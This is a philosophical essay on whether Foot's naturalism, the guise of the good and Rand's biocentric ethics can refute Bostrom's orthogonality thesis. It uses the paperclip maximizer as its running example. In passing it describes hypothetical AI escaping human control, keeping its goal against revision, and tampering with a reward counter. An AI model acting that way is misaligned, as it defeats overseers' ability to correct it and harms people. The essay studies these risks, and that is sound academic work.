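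Foot's theory therefore has to pick out the functions that matter, which are those of the human will. As Levy reconstructs it, something is a real reason for people if human beings characteristically treat it as a reason and treating it that way has a function in human life. He tests this on lions. A male that takes over a pride often kills the previous male's cubs so that the females will mate with him sooner. If lions could think about reasons, they would probably recognise a reason to kill cubs. By the same rule, that reason would be real, and lions that acted on it would be virtuous.

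Levy thinks that human beings raise the same problem. Coyotes live differently in the wilderness, on ranch land and in Los Angeles, and a coyote that lives on city rubbish isn't defective for failing to live like one in Yellowstone. People also make a living in many ways, including organised crime. Crime is a way people make a living, whereas having three legs is not a way cats do, even if a three-legged cat can survive. If a way of life is enough to create reasons, a successful gangster has real reasons for what he does and is virtuous for recognising them. Levy regards this as a reductio ad absurdum of Foot's theory.

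Foot's defenders would not accept Levy's reconstruction. Lott and Hacker-Wright think that it takes practical wisdom to say how human beings should live, so the ways people manage to survive do not set the standard. This view excludes the gangster, but they must still answer Moosavi's question of why such a standard counts as natural.

The lions are a bigger problem for an argument about machines, because a defender of Foot could accept what Levy says about them. Lions are not people, and perhaps an intelligent lion would reason well in killing cubs. But if paperclip maximizers were a kind of their own, a maximizer that saw a reason to take the Earth apart might be reasoning well too. Step 3 would then be true but would not rule out the goal that worries people. To rule it out, the naturalist needs a standard that applies to every reasoner, which Woodcock thinks belongs to Kant's ethics,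 not Foot's.

Even if there is such a standard, it remains to be shown that a highly intelligent agent must meet it.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that high intelligence, in one sense of the word, includes the ability to think about one's goals. They do not discuss Foot. They criticize an argument which concludes that AI threatens the survival of humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true.

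Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true of a different kind of intelligence. A machine would escape human control if it had general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis is true of intelligence in Bostrom's instrumental sense, which is skill at reaching given goals. But the thesis is doubtful for general intelligence, because people can also reflect on their goals and change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that there were better things to do. It is also doubtful that a machine with only instrumental intelligence would escape control.

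They support the second half of this dilemma with game-playing programs. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to step outside that "frame" and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can widen its frame this far could not also ask whether winning matters. They find it arbitrary that people who worry about AI expect a vastly improved Go program to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

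They illustrate the two kinds of intelligence with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general is a poor example of someone who questions her ends, because she can keep redefining the problem of how to win the war without asking whether it is worth winning. Bostrom would expect a superintelligence to behave the same way, freely changing its instrumental goals to serve a fixed final goal.

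Some Aristotelians would also deny that reasoning more broadly is enough to arrive at good ends. In The New Atlantis' *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI*, R. J. Snell separates technical reason, which finds means to a given goal, from practical reason, which judges what people ought to do. He argues that practical reason must start from a substantive account of the human good. Logic and analysis cannot supply that account, in his view, and he calls them "valueless tools willingly in service of any master". He and Bostrom therefore agree at least that making a machine better at logic and analysis would not by itself make it wise about ends.

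### Judging a goal by that goal

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal but would rarely change it. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximizer to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs some test for comparing the two goals, and while it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips. So, like Yudkowsky's maximizer, it nearly always keeps the goal it has.

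He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, containing 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer rewrites its goal, but only because it works out that obeying would lead to more paperclips and so serve its original goal.

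Häggström also answers the complaint about the Go program by distinguishing between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe that it is. The Go program can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", the claim is false, and an intelligent program will not believe it.

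A follower of Geach or Foot would reject this use of "better". On their view, whether a person is good, like whether a knife is good, does not depend on the speaker's goals. Häggström considers definitions that do not depend on the program's goal. Suppose that a bad act is one that breaks the Ten Commandments. The program could agree that killing everyone would be bad in this sense and reply that it cares only about Go. So his case really depends on whether a moral truth could motivate an agent with no prior concern for morality, not on what "better" means.

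Häggström accepts that he might be wrong about this. Most of his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if knowing them compelled such an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He also admits that part of his reasoning is somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maximizer could not rise above its goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never had the simple goal of making paperclips. That answer assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal of this kind, which is part of what the critics dispute.

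Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), makes a similar reply that depends less on how the machine would use evaluative words. The orthogonality thesis concerns goals, not knowledge of ethics. A superintelligence might write the best papers on moral philosophy but have no wish to do what they recommended. It might also be able to revise its final goal but, for the reason Häggström gives, have no motive to do so.

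Müller and Cannon considered the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation. They replied that it would raise new questions, including whether a superintelligence with no motivation could exist and whether it would be dangerous. But the paperclip maximizer lacks only moral motivation, and it has a very strong motive to make paperclips.

Dung considers the objection that people regularly reflect on their final goals and change them. He suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. This isn't convincing, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and Foot's farm boy gave up his life. Dung also suggests that people and AI systems may simply differ, which is enough for his purpose. The human case shows that some intelligent agents revise their ends on reflection, but to contradict Bostrom, a naturalist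 needs to show that all sufficiently intelligent agents would revise certain ends.

### If moral judgements must motivate

Moral internalism may seem to fill this gap. In the strong form that Dung discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, so it would seem bound to have some motivation to act on them.

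The premises of this argument have substantial support among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% towards the opposite view. Many internalists hold only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Foot's later theory implies that the maximizer is not fully rational, so this weaker version would give her followers no reason to expect the maximizer to behave well.

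Dung argues that even the strong version does not rule out a dangerous machine. He considers the amoralist, who understands moral theory very well, and might even teach it as a professor, but doesn't care about it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such people could exist, but they say that an amoralist who calls an act wrong is not sincerely making a moral judgement. He may, for example, be using "wrong" to mean roughly what other people call wrong.

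If a superintelligence says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism likewise implies that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. But strong internalism does not rule out such a machine, and Dung writes that this "is not comforting."

A naturalist could answer that a machine unable to make sincere moral judgements is not intelligent in every respect. That may be right, but as Yudkowsky argues about "true" understanding, what the machine lacks makes no difference to what it can do. Internalism also makes the Tall Order harder to meet, because the more that sincere moral judgement involves, the harder it is to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent must arrive at it.

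### Defective but possible

Foot's theory itself gives a reason to expect that there could be capable agents with bad ends. Individuals can exist even if they fail to meet the standard for their kind, as a slow deer does. If the maximizer falls short of the standard for reasoners, it is a defective reasoner, but it could still exist. Foot did not write about machines, so this application of her theory is a reconstruction.

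The logic of Aristotelian categoricals also prevents us from inferring a limit on a particular machine's goals from a truth about reasoners in general. "The monarch butterfly goes through five larval stages" is true even though most monarchs die before they finish. If "rational agents pursue good ends" is a true statement of the same form, it is compatible with any number of rational agents that don't. McDowell used this feature of categoricals to argue against the idea that facts about a species can bind a rational wolf.

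Foot is very unlikely to have wanted a stronger conclusion about human beings, because a theory on which Nazis could not exist or plan effectively would have been no use to her. She told Voorhoeve that the news of the concentration camps had turned her towards moral philosophy. She wanted to be able to say to a Nazi, "But we are right, and you are wrong", and she thought the moral theories of the time gave that statement no substance.

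Some defects make a creature less capable. A slow deer is easier to catch, and a paperclip maximizer that planned badly would make fewer paperclips. But having a worthless goal would not make the maximizer produce fewer. Voorhoeve made a related point to Foot, that failing to act on a reason one accepts seems to be a different fault from not accepting the reason at all. Foot replied that human life needs both efficiency about means and recognition of good reasons, so a lack of either is a defect in practical rationality. Foot may be right, but someone could still have one of these abilities without the other, just as people need both sight and hearing but can lose one and keep the other.

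Foot herself made a similar distinction in 1978, when she wrote about a fearless murderer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she denied that the murder was an act of courage, because courage means mastering fear in pursuit of good ends, but she allowed that people can be daring or bold without any commitment to goodness. Aristotle likewise separated practical wisdom from cleverness in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness is the ability to hit whatever target one has chosen, and it is admirable if the target is good and villainous if it is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. Bostrom's "intelligence" is close to Aristotle's cleverness, so an Aristotelian can deny that the maximizer is wise and still expect it to be extremely clever.

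### Whether a thoroughly bad reasoner reasons at all

The naturalist's best answer is that the maximizer is not reasoning at all, even badly. A slow deer is recognisably a deer because so much else about it is as it should be. Something with no legs, heart or lungs would lack too much to be a deer. Similarly, Thompson's imaginary shark isn't eating, because it swallows fish but gets no nourishment from them.

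An agent may need some good ends to count as a reasoner. A miser cares too much about money, but he also has many ordinary ends. He wants to avoid pain, likes some people better than others and can see that a joke has gone too far. A paperclip maximizer has no ordinary final ends, so on this view it is too defective to count as a reasoner. Hlobil and Nieswandt mention a comparable idea about belief, that perhaps nobody counts as a thinker unless they follow basic rules of logic at least some of the time. If an agent must have some good ends to have any ends, then no agent can have paperclips as its only final goal, and the orthogonality thesis is false as Bostrom words it.

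A difficulty with this answer is that the maximizer does much of its reasoning well. It predicts events accurately, plans years ahead and changes its plans when the evidence changes. Foot counted skill in finding means as part of practical rationality, so the maximizer seems to have a large part of it. The naturalist has to say that bad ends make the rest of its reasoning defective too. Foot did write that every criterion of practical rationality derives from goodness of the will. Levy disagrees, because someone who wants an evil thing still has a reason to use a means that works. People readily say that a poisoner had good reason to choose a slow poison, which supports Levy's view.

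Even if the naturalist is right that the maximizer neither reasons nor has final goals, it is still a machine that forecasts what each available action would do and takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. Its forecasts are just as accurate, and its factories produce just as many paperclips. Similarly, the fish that Thompson's shark swallows are no safer because the shark isn't eating them. Bostrom would have to reword his thesis without the terms "agent" and "goal", but people would have the same reason to fear the machine.

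To show that such a machine would be limited, the naturalist has to identify something it could not do without good ends. One candidate is cooperation. Foot argued in 1959 that people who live among others need to be just, and a machine that nobody trusted might achieve little. But this would make honesty only an instrumental goal, which the machine could drop once it no longer needed partners.

Understanding people is a more interesting candidate for a kind of reasoning that requires good ends. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell argued that an outsider could not learn to apply a word such as "courageous" to new cases without seeing the point of admiring courage, because courageous acts might have nothing in common that anyone could describe in neutral terms. If he was right, a machine with no grasp of what makes things worth caring about would keep misjudging people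 and be worse at predicting them. But McDowell required only that the outsider try to make sense of the admiration, not that he share it. A novelist can work out what a fanatic would find glorious without agreeing with him. A machine might understand human values in the same way and use that understanding only to make more paperclips.

According to Dung, an opponent of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires certain final goals. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested a connection of this kind between learning about the world and learning to respond to ethical considerations. Whether the connection exists depends on how minds and machines learn, not on how practical reason is defined.

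## Whether a goal must look good to the agent that holds it

People with bad goals usually see something good in them. A thief likes the money, and a man who takes revenge thinks his enemy deserves it. The doctrine of the guise of the good makes a stronger claim, that nobody can want or intend something without seeing it as good in some respect. A naturalist who accepted this doctrine could challenge the orthogonality thesis by showing that a capable agent could not see anything good in making paperclips, without proving that capable agents must have good goals.

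In its basic form, the doctrine of the guise of the good holds that whatever people want looks good to them. Tenenbaum (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good*, distinguishes it from moral internalism. The good that a person sees need not be moral and may be pleasure or safety, so a psychopath who cares nothing for morality may still pursue what looks good to him. The basic doctrine also doesn't imply that people want everything that looks good to them, so a machine could see that kindness was good and have no wish to be kind.

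### A saucer of mud

The best-known modern source for the doctrine is *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, though scholars disagree about whether she held it in its usual form. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In one of her examples, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people who live there. Someone could keep asking him "What for?", but the question would have no further use once he gave what Anscombe called a desirability-characterisation, which states what is desirable about the thing he wants.

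Anscombe imagined someone who says "I want a saucer of mud". Other people ask what he wants it for, and he replies that he doesn't want it for anything. They then try to find out what he sees in it. Anscombe thought he would be talking "fair nonsense" if he answered that philosophers have taught us that anything can be an object of desire, and that he just happens to want this. He could easily make himself understood by saying that mud is good for his skin, or that it reminds him of the river where he grew up. Without an answer of this kind, nobody can tell what he means by "want".

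Tenenbaum points out that the example is odd partly because of its grammar. People want to do things, or want things to be the case, and a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs. But the man could say that he wants to own a saucer of mud, and other philosophers have used examples without this flaw. Joseph Raz describes a person who wants to count blades of grass, which closely resembles Bostrom's example of an agent that wants only to count grains of sand.

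Anscombe accepted that people do some things for no particular reason, such as doodling during a telephone call. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, therefore takes her to require only that some series of questions about why a person wants something must end in a desirability-characterisation. But she thought there would be no intentional action if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave. The paperclip maximizer can give other answers about nearly everything it does. It buys ore to make steel and makes steel to make wire. It has trouble answering only when someone asks what it wants the paperclips for.

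The end does not have to be a good one either. Anscombe's example is a Nazi who thinks that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour killing Jews. "Befits a Nazi" is a desirability-characterisation, so there is no point in asking him what he wants to do it for. She added that his reasoning is still open to attack. Other people can understand what he wants and judge it evil. She also held that the good takes many forms, and that recognising one of them in something does not compel anyone to want it. For example, a person can agree that a swim would be pleasant without wanting to swim.

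### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn, whom Foot credited with correcting her 1972 article, described a stranger case in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). A man is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and silence doesn't bother him. He sees nothing good about a radio being on.

Quinn used the man against a common theory of desire and reasons. According to this theory, a desire is a disposition that combines with beliefs to produce behaviour, and desires of this kind give people their reasons to act. His argument runs roughly as follows:

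1. If a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, the man desires that radios be on.
2. If such desires give people reasons, he has a reason to turn on the radios he sees.
3. He has no such reason, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh.
4. So a mere disposition does not give anyone a reason to act.

Quinn thought that an ordinary desire makes an action reasonable because the person sees something good in what they want.

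The third step depends on intuition, and a defender of the theory could say that the example leaves out most of what desire involves. People who want something usually look forward to it and feel pleased when they get it. Suppose the man becomes tense near a silent radio and feels relieved when it plays. He then seems to have a reason to turn it on. But relief is obviously good, so this version also fits Quinn's view.

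Quinn's conclusion is about the man's reasons, and the man turns on radios whether or not he has a reason to. He could also have this condition and be very intelligent. If he became much better at planning, he might learn which warehouses held the most radios, buy them all, and turn on far more radios than before. By Quinn's argument, he would have no more reason to do this than he had to turn on the first radio.

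### The argument applied to paperclips

Anscombe and Quinn were writing about people. A reconstruction of how someone might extend their ideas to the paperclip maximizer would look like this:

1. To have a final goal is to want something for its own sake.
2. To want something is to see it as good in some respect.
3. A highly intelligent agent could see nothing good in endless paperclips.
4. So no highly intelligent agent could have making endless paperclips as its final goal.

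If the premises are true, the orthogonality thesis fails for at least one goal, and presumably for many others that are equally empty. The argument would also explain why a paperclip maximizer needed the blind spot that Yudkowsky describes.

Each premise is open to question. Critics of the guise of the good deny that wanting something requires seeing it as good. Someone with a less demanding definition of a goal can deny that having one requires wanting anything. And an intelligent agent might well see something good in paperclips.

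### Wanting what looks bad

The philosophers Michael Stocker, in 1979, and David Velleman, in 1992, made the best-known attacks on the doctrine, mainly with counterexamples. Tenenbaum sorts cases like theirs into several kinds. In a case from Gary Watson, a squash player who has just lost feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent's face, though he sees nothing good in doing so. In another, Augustine recalls stealing a pear for the sake of doing wrong. Stocker also discussed depression, in which a person can see that it would be good to get up and telephone a friend but have no wish to do it. Depression is a problem for the view that people want whatever looks good to them, but it does not refute the basic doctrine, which is only that people see some good in whatever they want.

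Tenenbaum answers the squash case by treating desires as appearances, not beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, hitting his opponent might look good to the squash player even though he knows it isn't.

This reply rescues the doctrine but weakens the argument about paperclips. If wanting something requires only that it look good, a machine could know that paperclips were worthless and still want them because they continued to look good to it. A critic could object that a machine would be unlikely to work for centuries towards something it knew only looked good. But Tenenbaum, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, allows that people sometimes act irrationally, against their own considered judgement of what is best. The maximizer could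 be weak-willed in the same way for as long as it ran.

Babies and animals raise a different difficulty, because they want things without having a concept of goodness. Tenenbaum answers by comparing desire with belief. Belief aims at truth, but a person who believes that it is raining doesn't also need to believe that "it is raining" is true. Similarly, desire could aim at the good without any thought about goodness. *The Guise of the Good*, a survey article, reports Tenenbaum's further suggestion that a creature counts as seeing something as good if it moves in the right way from tentative attractions to settled decisions. A machine that weighs several promising plans and settles on one seems to do something similar, so a condition loose enough to include babies may also include the maximizer.

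The most discussed counterexample is Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who seems to pursue evil because it is evil. Anscombe replied that even he is after something good, the freedom of a will that submits to nobody. Velleman complained that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who loves the good like everyone else. Raz thought that Satan deliberately inverts ordinary values and that other people can understand the attraction of doing so, but that Satan is not acting for reasons. Raz's later paper *The Guise of the Bad* distinguishes doing something for the reason that it is bad from being moved by the features that make it bad. A sadist, for example, might be moved by his victim's pain, which makes his act bad, while seeing the act as enjoyable. Raz still defends the guise of the good and argues that such cases only appear to conflict with it.

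Unlike Satan, the paperclip maximizer has nothing against the good, and it would make just as many paperclips if they turned out to be good. Satan matters to the argument mainly because, if Velleman is right about him, an agent can want something without seeing any good in it. Quinn's man could then simply want radios to be on.

### Acting on a reason that one thinks is no reason

Examples alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, since each side finds the other's examples either unintelligible or easy to redescribe. Kieran Setiya (2010) offered a more general argument. He accepted Anscombe's idea that a person who acts intentionally can answer the question "Why?", but denied that the answer must present the action as good. Suppose John goes back to check his front door for the fifth time because it might be unlocked. That can be his reason for going back even if, because he checked a minute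 ago, it gives him no reason at all to do so. Setiya saw no obstacle to John's believing both things about himself. John would then be acting intentionally without seeing any good in what he was doing.

Tenenbaum replies that two statements can both be true even though nobody can coherently believe both about themselves. In Moore's standard example, it may be raining while a woman doesn't believe it is, but she can't sensibly think "it is raining and I don't believe that it is." Perhaps John's two thoughts clash in the same way. This reply shows that Setiya's argument has a gap, but not that his conclusion is false. The woman's thought is absurd because believing something involves taking it to be true. John's would be absurd for a similar reason only if acting involved taking the action to be good, which is the point in dispute. Many people who repeatedly check their doors say exactly what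 John thinks.

Velleman later proposed that action has a different built-in aim, conscious control of one's own behaviour. On this view, catching a falling cup is a full action when one does it because one has decided to, but not when it is a reflex. The maximizer, which does what it has decided to do, could then act in the full sense without seeing any good in paperclips. Tenenbaum objects that Velleman's theory leaves unclear why acting for bad reasons deserves criticism, since a person can do so in full control. This objection concerns how to criticise agents and leaves open which agents could exist.

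Some philosophers save the doctrine by making it a claim about what is normal. *The Guise of the Good* compares this version to "birds lay eggs", which is true even though many birds never do. Likewise, it could be true that agents act for what they see as good even if some agents don't. As with Thompson's similar account of statements about a life form, the maximizer could then be one of the exceptions. The survey adds that exceptions are harder to make sense of here than among birds, because a seagull's genes can explain why she doesn't lay eggs, but rational agents as such have no typical genes, bodies or surroundings.

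### Two accounts of a goal

The reconstructed argument also assumed that having a final goal means wanting something. This is correct on a thick account of goals, where a goal is an end that the agent takes to be worth pursuing. On a deflationary account, a goal is whatever state the system's behaviour reliably steers towards, regardless of what the system thinks of it.

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, adopts a deflationary account of goals based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. On this account, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Typically, such a system heads for a certain state from many different situations and restores that state after a disturbance. Dung thinks such goals are more than an observer's interpretation, because the behaviour really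 does follow these patterns.

Dung applies this test to a range of cases in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Bacteria pass because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A table fails, and so does a pocket calculator, which gives correct answers but does not keep seeking or maintaining any state. A chess program may have the goal of capturing its opponent's queen, and a language model the goal of predicting text accurately. Quinn's man would clearly have the goal of turning on radios.

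A deflationary account needs some way to tell final goals from instrumental ones, since the paperclip maximizer steers towards having steel as reliably as towards having paperclips. Its behaviour in changed conditions can separate them. If the maximizer learned to make paperclips more easily from plastic, it would stop seeking steel. The test works less well when two states always occur together. If a counter has always registered every paperclip correctly, the machine's past behaviour fits the goal of raising the number on the counter as well as it fits the goal of making paperclips. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only if the machine could tamper with the counter.

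Some people will also find the deflationary account too generous. Dung mentions video-game programs that circle forever because this collects rewards. It seems strained to say that such a program wants to circle, and we need not suppose that it sees any merit in doing so. Dung can agree, because *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats acting for reasons as a separate, more demanding dimension of agency. An agent meets this demanding standard if it has beliefs, can represent its reasons as reasons, and can reflect on them and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether there are other ways to meet it.

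The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a lower standard for acting for reasons. He argues that some learning systems already meet it, because they predict what each action would lead to and choose by the value of the results. They therefore act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung regards this as a sophisticated way of pursuing goals, not as acting for reasons in the traditional sense.

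If the thick account is right and the maximizer has no opinion about whether paperclips are worth making, it has no final goal. Like the view that it does not reason at all, this conclusion changes only what people should call its behaviour. Bostrom's thesis has some protection because he allowed for systems with nothing that clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. Peli Grietzer, a critic of the thesis, even claims that rational agents have no goals. The deflationary account is more useful to people who have to deal with the machine, because they can use it to predict what the machine will do.

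A defender of the thick account could reply that people often give up work that has come to seem pointless, so an agent that saw nothing good in paperclips might stop making them. However, people who give up such work usually have something else they would rather do, even if it is only resting. A machine that steers towards nothing but paperclips has no other use for its time.

### Whether naturalism can tighten the requirement

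The maximizer may in any case satisfy the thick account. It might find paperclips elegant, or think that a universe full of them would be beautifully orderly. According to *The Guise of the Good*, defenders of the doctrine agree that an agent can act on its own conception of the good, "with no special restrictions". If so, an agent can have almost any goal, as long as it can find something good about it.

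Velleman and Peter Railton argue that this is a general weakness of the doctrine. It is false if "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, because people don't always aim at that, and it is trivially true if "good" just means whatever people aim at. Thomas Hobbes accepted something like the trivial version when he wrote that people call good whatever they desire. On his view, the maximizer would count paperclips as good because it wanted them. Tenenbaum thinks a notion of the good can avoid both problems by limiting what counts as practical reasoning without listing the things that are good. But ruling out paperclips as a goal seems to require something closer to a list.

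Geach's account of "good" might exclude one of the maximizer's answers. The machine could truthfully say that it makes good paperclips, which hold papers firmly without tearing them. But being good as paperclips doesn't explain what is good about having more of them. Thumbscrews can be good in the same sense, and nobody has to see anything desirable in a world full of them. So "good of its kind" is not by itself a desirability-characterisation. "Elegant" and "orderly" do seem to be, and people do admire the paperclip's design.

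Anscombe herself had a stricter requirement, which gives the naturalist a better argument. E. J. Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981) quotes her as saying that the good the agent has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", although the agent may be wrong to think that the thing it wants has that good. A man can want a useless medicine because he believes it will make him healthy. He is wrong about the medicine, but health really is a form of good. A naturalist could use Foot's theory to derive the real forms of good from what human beings need. On this reconstruction, an agent could want paperclips only if it connected them with one of those forms.

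This combination still leaves the maximizer several ways to want paperclips. Beauty is probably on any list of human goods, and the machine only has to see some beauty in paperclips, perhaps mistakenly. The naturalist could add that a superintelligence would not make such a mistake. But paperclips may really have a little beauty, and the doctrine does not require an agent to want things in proportion to how good they are. Davidson did propose that someone who judges one action better than another wants to do it more. A machine that followed this principle and judged values correctly would not destroy forests for the slight beauty of paperclips. But Davidson himself granted that people seem to think one thing better and want another more, and a machine might do the same.

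The list also has to apply to the machine, which raises the earlier problem of whose life form sets the standard. A list of human goods may not apply to the maximizer, and the maximizer's own list could begin with paperclips. Anscombe's requirement covers any agent, but it concerns what it takes for us to understand that agent's wants. When she discussed the answer "for no particular reason", she explained that calling it senseless means that we cannot understand the person who gives it. A machine might steer towards paperclips even if human beings could not understand what it saw in them.

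A stricter list of forms of good would also have trouble accounting for what human beings want. Anscombe's Nazi gives an intelligible answer because people recognise doing what befits one's role as a form of good, however monstrous his idea of that role. If a naturalist keeps this form of good on the list, the machine can answer that it befits a paperclip maximizer to make paperclips. Removing it because such a role serves no human need would imply that the Nazi did not really want to do what he spent his last hour doing.

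## Whether only living things can have goals

Biocentric metaethics limits which things can want anything at all, whereas the guise of the good limits what an agent can want. Under most versions of biocentric metaethics, a machine that is not alive cannot want anything.

This view is separate from the biocentrism in environmental ethics that Basl attacked with his argument about corkscrews. The American philosopher Paul Taylor defended biocentrism in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He called organisms "teleological centers of life", meaning each pursues its own good in its own way, whether or not it is aware of doing so. Taylor's view concerns how people should treat living things such as oaks and beetles, and a paperclip maximizer could know that the view was true and still cut down the oaks.

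### Rand's argument

The best-known argument that values and goals exist only because living things can die comes from the Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand. In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1964), she defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Values and goals exist only for something that can act to achieve a goal in the face of an alternative.
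2. The one fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it. Matter changes its form but never ceases to exist, while an organism that fails to sustain itself dies.
3. So only living things can have values or goals.
4. Lesser goals need an ultimate goal to serve, and life is the only thing that is an end in itself.
5. So an organism's own life is the standard of what is good or bad for it.

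To support the third step, Rand imagines an immortal, indestructible robot. It moves and acts, but nothing can damage or change it. She says it would have nothing to gain or lose, and so "no interests and no goals".

*Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (Moen 2012) gives a sympathetic account of Rand's reasoning. Rand thought that people get the concept of a value from watching creatures act for the sake of something, as when a cat chases a mouse and the mouse runs away. Each animal is doing what keeps it alive. On her view, talking about values without mentioning lives that can go better or worse is like talking about libraries without mentioning books.

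The first three steps exclude the paperclip maximizer because it is not alive. The last two imply that even a living maximizer ought to value paperclips only for what they did for its survival. But Rand thought that human beings, unlike plants and other animals, can choose goals that destroy them. So for beings that choose their goals, the last two steps are about which goals they should have, and only the first three limit which goals they can have.

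### The indestructible robot

In her first step Rand requires an alternative, but in her second she offers only one, life or death. An indestructible robot could face many others. It could bend a piece of wire into a paperclip or leave it straight, and the result would depend on what it did. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a related point in his *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*. He agrees that people must exist to have any choices, but denies that this settles how they should make all their other choices.

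Huemer also doubts that only living things face the alternative of existing or not. Fire can destroy a house, and although the matter in the house survives, so does the matter in an animal that dies. A storm cloud even has to do something to keep existing, because it disperses unless it keeps absorbing water vapour. But it would be absurd to conclude that water vapour is good for the cloud.

He then considers three versions of the robot. If it is not conscious, he agrees that it has no values, but this suggests that values depend on consciousness, not on life. If it is conscious but has no feelings, desires or moral beliefs, he again agrees, but it seems to lack values because it lacks one of those. Finally, he imagines a robot that loves several people, has a passion for classical music, wants philosophical knowledge and cannot die. It seems clear that this robot has values. Rand did add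 that nothing can affect her robot, which would make it unable to perceive anything. That might well explain why it had no values, but the explanation would not depend on whether it could die.

Moen reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two robots. One can be destroyed and has to act to prevent it, but feels nothing. Moen thinks its actions would just be "moving stuff around", with no significance for the robot. The other cannot be destroyed but has a full range of human emotions, and would be very sad if its house burned down, so it clearly has a reason not to burn the house down. Moen also describes a patient who can pay five dollars for an anaesthetic before an operation. The anaesthetic would prevent agony but change nothing else about how the operation turns out. The patient has an obvious reason to pay, even though survival does not depend on it.

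The transhumanist writer Gennady Stolyarov objects for a different reason in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Some of Rand's followers had used the robot to argue against extending human life indefinitely. Stolyarov replies that people who never aged could still die in accidents, so they would not be like the robot. He adds that even an indestructible robot with a human mind could enjoy painting, music, inventions and games.

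Defenders of Rand can answer that feelings exist because they helped creatures survive, so a being that could not die would have none. Moen accepts that feelings are for survival, but argues that a feeling can exist without serving any purpose. For example, people who suddenly became indestructible would presumably still feel pain.

Bach Ho's *A Defense of Egoism* (2017) develops the last two steps in much more detail than Rand did. Ho argues that a living thing's only end is to survive, and rejects Foot and Thompson's view that its end depends on its species. On this view, growth counts as a way of sustaining oneself, but reproducing and helping others are not part of the standard. But this thesis about what living things are for gives no reason to think that nonliving things cannot have goals.

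The best defence of the third step relies on what makes a goal belong to the thing that pursues it, not on the robot. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep returning to a stable state. If an observer may call any such state a goal, the word no longer distinguishes the standards a system sets for itself from the functions people assign to it. This is a fair objection to a very permissive version of the deflationary account of goals. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees leaves the room at 15, it is working badly only because someone wanted the room warmer, whereas a cell that stops taking in nutrients falls apart regardless of what anyone wanted from it.

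### Systems that make themselves

A scientific counterpart to this defence has gained ground in biology. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes the idea that living things differ from hurricanes because they do things for reasons, though some biologists reject the word "agency" for nonhuman organisms.

The view that only living things can have goals draws partly on Hans Jonas, who wrote about the precariousness of life in 1966. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, summarises two of his ideas. An organism has to keep doing physical work or it will decay, which Jonas called its thermodynamic predicament. But because the organism does this work itself, it also has some control over what happens to it, which he called "needful freedom". A program has neither the predicament nor the freedom. People can store, erase and reload it as often as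 they like, and it does nothing to stay in existence.

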